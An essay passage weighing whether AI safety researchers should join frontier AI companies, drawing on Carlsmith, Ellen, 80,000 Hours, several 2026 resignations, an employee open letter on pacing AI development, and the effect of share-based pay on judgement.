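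Carlsmith explained why treating choices as policies need not lead Anthropic to shut down alone. Some of its competitors would carry on whatever anyone else did, so their choices aren't correlated with Anthropic's. But this reasoning doesn't help an individual researcher much, because safety researchers read the same essays and take advice from the same few organisations, and many of them may well make the same choice.

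He also said that he would see it as a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing in public roughly as much as he wanted. If he came to think that joining had been a mistake, he hoped he would admit it and leave. He thought that Anthropic itself might one day have to drop out of the race even if its competitors did not. His essay does not specify what would show that the day had come, and readers asked about this.

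### The case for refusing

Some people who fear AI advise everyone to refuse jobs at AI companies, even in safety. They think much of the safety research there is only an excuse for building the next model, and, like Anthropic's critics, they doubt that the rest can be separated from selling AI. Their standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to give more answers like the ones the raters preferred. Researchers developed this method partly to make models do what people want, but it also made chatbots marketable.

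Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, adds that managers can move a safety researcher to work she never signed up for. He also thinks a company that looks serious about safety can more easily recruit idealistic engineers and win over politicians. So a researcher might help her employer build more dangerous models even if nobody ever uses her results.

Critics are equally doubtful that she could change the company or warn the public. She would have to rise to an influential position without adopting her colleagues' assumptions, and then persuade them to act against their financial interests. If she wanted to warn the public instead, she would need secrets that companies share only with senior staff. She could probably give such a warning only once, and outsiders might not find the evidence as alarming as she did.

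A reader of Ellen's post replied that if she turned the job down, someone less worried about safety would take it, and that if enough worried people stayed away, the company's staff would gradually stop worrying. Ellen answered that people should not treat this only as an individual decision. She said that if the organisations that give career advice stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community might realise that the work needed restricting. Their exchange is in effect about what would happen if everyone like her refused, the kind of question Carlsmith left open.

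### Which job, and compared with what

The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, which had recommended some of the jobs Ellen objected to, takes a middle position. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated in August 2024) divides jobs by their main effect. Alignment research, work on safety policies and protecting models from theft may reduce the danger even if the company as a whole increases it. Most other jobs, including sales, recruitment and making models more capable, chiefly help the company grow and bring powerful AI closer. 80,000 Hours recommends avoiding these unless one has great confidence in the company's leaders.

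The distinction is useful but imprecise. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that alignment research can speed up AI and that experts disagree about which research has reduced risk overall, though it guesses that much of this research has. A researcher can ask a narrower question, such as whether the company would pay for her project if it did nothing to improve the product.

80,000 Hours also rejects the excuse that taking a harmful job makes no difference because someone else would do it. A company usually hires the applicant it expects to do the job best, so if the work is harmful, she will probably do more harm than the next applicant would. High salaries and rapid hiring suggest that these companies are short of talent, in which case she adds to the total work they do. Even if an equally good applicant would take her place, 80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work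 oneself.

A safety worker also deserves less credit if someone else would have done the job, just as MacAskill's charity worker does. Suppose Ana and Ben want the same safety job, and whoever doesn't get it will do research at a nonprofit. The numbers are invented and show how much good each would do.

| Who takes the company job | Good done in the company | Good done at the nonprofit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
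| Ana | 10 | 3, by Ben | 13 |
| Ben | 8 | 7, by Ana | 15 |

Ana is better than Ben at both jobs, but she should let him have the company job. If she compared only how well each of them would do that job, she would get the wrong answer. If the nonprofit had no money to hire anyone, though, she should take the company job, because her 10 there is more than Ben's 8. Carlsmith similarly said that anyone who imagines the world without Anthropic must also imagine what its staff would be doing instead.

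### Working inside and outside

Henrik Skaug Sætra, Mark Coeckelbergh and John Danaher describe a similar choice as the AI ethicist's "dirty hands" problem. Their ethicist discovers that AI is doing harm, and finds that he can say so most effectively by allying himself with the companies responsible. From inside, he can speak directly to people with the power to change things. But he may become preoccupied with small technical repairs, and the company can cite him as proof that it takes ethics seriously. From outside, he can propose much larger changes and keep his credibility, but people in power may dismiss him as a crank. He may not be fully independent there either, since technology companies fund much academic research.

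Timnit Gebru studied the ethics of AI at Google. The company seemingly forced her out after she co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, and she then founded an independent institute. Some writers who cite her case suggest that anyone who works with such a company should imagine challenging it and consider whether it would listen to them, ignore them or punish them.

Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher also warn that if every critic allied with the companies, the companies would become more powerful and more respectable. That is a good objection to a general rule of working inside. But if every critic stayed outside, the public would know less about what the companies were doing, and fewer people would object in company meetings. They therefore favour a combination of the two, along with stronger government regulation. For a newcomer choosing between them, it matters which side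 is short of people. In 2025 Carlsmith took seriously the worry that Anthropic was already absorbing too much of the talent in AI safety, and accepted that he would be adding to the problem.

### People who left

Several employees who left AI companies in 2026 explained why, though not all had worked on safety. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned with a letter saying that the world was "in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* quotes him as saying that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*, which mocks the letter as vague, reports that he said he had seen this in himself as well as in the organisation. In the passages it quotes, Sharma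 names no decision that Anthropic should have made differently, so an outsider can learn little from them about the company.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI the same week, objected to the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. People tell it about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that advertisers might use that information to manipulate them. She had joined to help OpenAI anticipate such problems and concluded that it had stopped asking the questions she wanted to answer. Someone whose job has lost its purpose has a good reason to leave, even if she is not sure that the company does more harm than good.

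Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid jobs like his unless they trust the company. In his resignation posts, he asked other researchers whether they should keep working quietly because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to "call for different conditions". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

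Jacob Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares vested. Leaving so early makes it hard to accuse him of seeking money, but it also limits what he could have seen. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that it would as the pressure grew.

Two senior colleagues supported Coxon in public while remaining at the company. Evan Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes him as saying that the risk from present models is low, and that he worries about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, and that researchers could only "nudge" AI systems towards better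 behaviour (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). So at least some senior staff can warn the public without resigning. Hubinger's and Marks's warnings probably carried more weight because they still worked there, although Coxon's resignation prompted them to speak.

Public resignations are a poor sample of employees' opinions, because contented employees rarely publish essays about staying and many who leave unhappy say nothing. The resignations do show that people who largely agree about the danger can disagree about whether to work for the company that creates it.

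### Staying and asking for a way to slow down

In July 2026, employees of several frontier developers warned in a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control it. They said competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to ..." automated AI development.

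More than 1,300 people eventually signed, by Nolan's count. They were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks this helped, because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or when to act. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how much they disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately slowing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

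Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, and that both companies welcomed the idea. The employees were not defying their employers. They risked little by signing, and their signatures don't show what they would do if their company refused to slow down. Still, the request was sensible, because companies that are each waiting for the others to stop need a way to stop together.

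Employees could go further with a conditional pledge. Each might promise to stop working on a certain kind of training run once half the researchers at every leading company had made the same promise. Nobody would have to stop before then, so no company would lose its researchers while its rivals kept theirs. The pledge could fail if the companies replaced the people who stopped, or if a company whose staff had not signed caught up. But people who say they stay only because leaving alone would be useless ought to find it attractive.

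### Pay, loyalty and gradual changes of mind

An employee deciding whether to stay has a large financial interest in the answer, because frontier developers pay much of their staff's earnings in shares. If she owned $2 million in shares, a safety measure that lowered the price by 10 per cent would cost her $200,000. Carlsmith recognised this conflict and decided to accept shares for the time being. He wanted to be able to give money away, but he also cared about his freedom, security and family.

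One Anthropic employee who holds shares told Carlsmith that they had hardly ever thought about the shares' value when arguing inside the company for something that would cost it money. Another reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. Promising the shares to charity only partly solves the problem, because someone who cares about the charity still wants the price to rise. According to another employee, Anthropic matches some early employees' donations three to one. If the company also gives its match in shares, the charity loses four dollars for every dollar that the employee's donated shares lose. It would be better to pay safety staff the same amount in cash, though they would still depend on the company for their salaries. Carlsmith discussed this policy but did not endorse it.

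The employee who played down the shares thought that colleagues' opinions and a secure, prestigious job had far more influence. Shaya Zarkesh's experience supports this. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a team that built its research infrastructure, and left about three months before publishing an open letter in November 2026. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) explains that Anthropic justifies staying at the frontier partly by distrusting its competitors. An employee who comes to think better of OpenAI therefore has to think worse of her own work, which is painful if she took the job to do good. Zarkesh fully appreciated how far such motives had shaped his reasoning only after he left.

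Zarkesh's account is persuasive about how the bias works, but it doesn't prove his new opinion is correct. He reached it during hundreds of conversations with people outside the company, who may have influenced him just as his colleagues had. He also credits Anthropic for delaying its next model and letting in outside evaluators.

An employee might also change her mind because she has learned something. Carlsmith was right to refuse to promise that he would never come to agree with his new colleagues, since he had joined partly to find out how AI companies work. To tell learning from drifting, she could write down her main beliefs before she starts, and the evidence that would change them. If a year later she thinks the danger is smaller but can't say what she has discovered, she should suspect that she has just got used to it.

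### Safeguards

The same method works for deciding when to leave. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has said that if he ran an AI company, no particular level of capability would make him stop. He would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would consider whether stopping would persuade governments or other companies to act, or only make them laugh. That is reasonable, but in unclear cases it relies heavily on his judgement when he would be under the most pressure.

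A researcher can write more definite conditions. She might decide to resign if her company trains a more capable model after its outside evaluators have called its safeguards inadequate, or if it moves her from safety research to making models more capable. The second is plausible, since 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for safety jobs. She could also set a date each year on which she will leave unless she can explain in writing what her work has achieved. Someone outside the company should keep a copy of these conditions, and she should have to convince that person before changing one that the company has already triggered.

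She will find it easier to keep her word if she can afford to quit. 80,000 Hours advises employees to stay financially and psychologically ready to quit, which may mean saving much of a high salary instead of taking on a large mortgage.

She should also settle what she may say in public before she signs a contract. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing employees promise not to criticise it or reveal the promise. More recently, Paul's *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* quotes Andreas Kirsch, who had recently left Google, as saying that contracts forbid staff to criticise the company publicly. Google replied that employees can raise concerns through its own channels without retaliation, but those channels don't inform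 the public.

Finally, she needs advice from people whose incomes don't depend on the company, and they are hard to find because the field is small. For example, 80,000 Hours discloses that Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president. Those ties don't make its advice wrong, but she should also consult someone who thinks the company ought to close, and show that person her conditions for leaving before she accepts the job.
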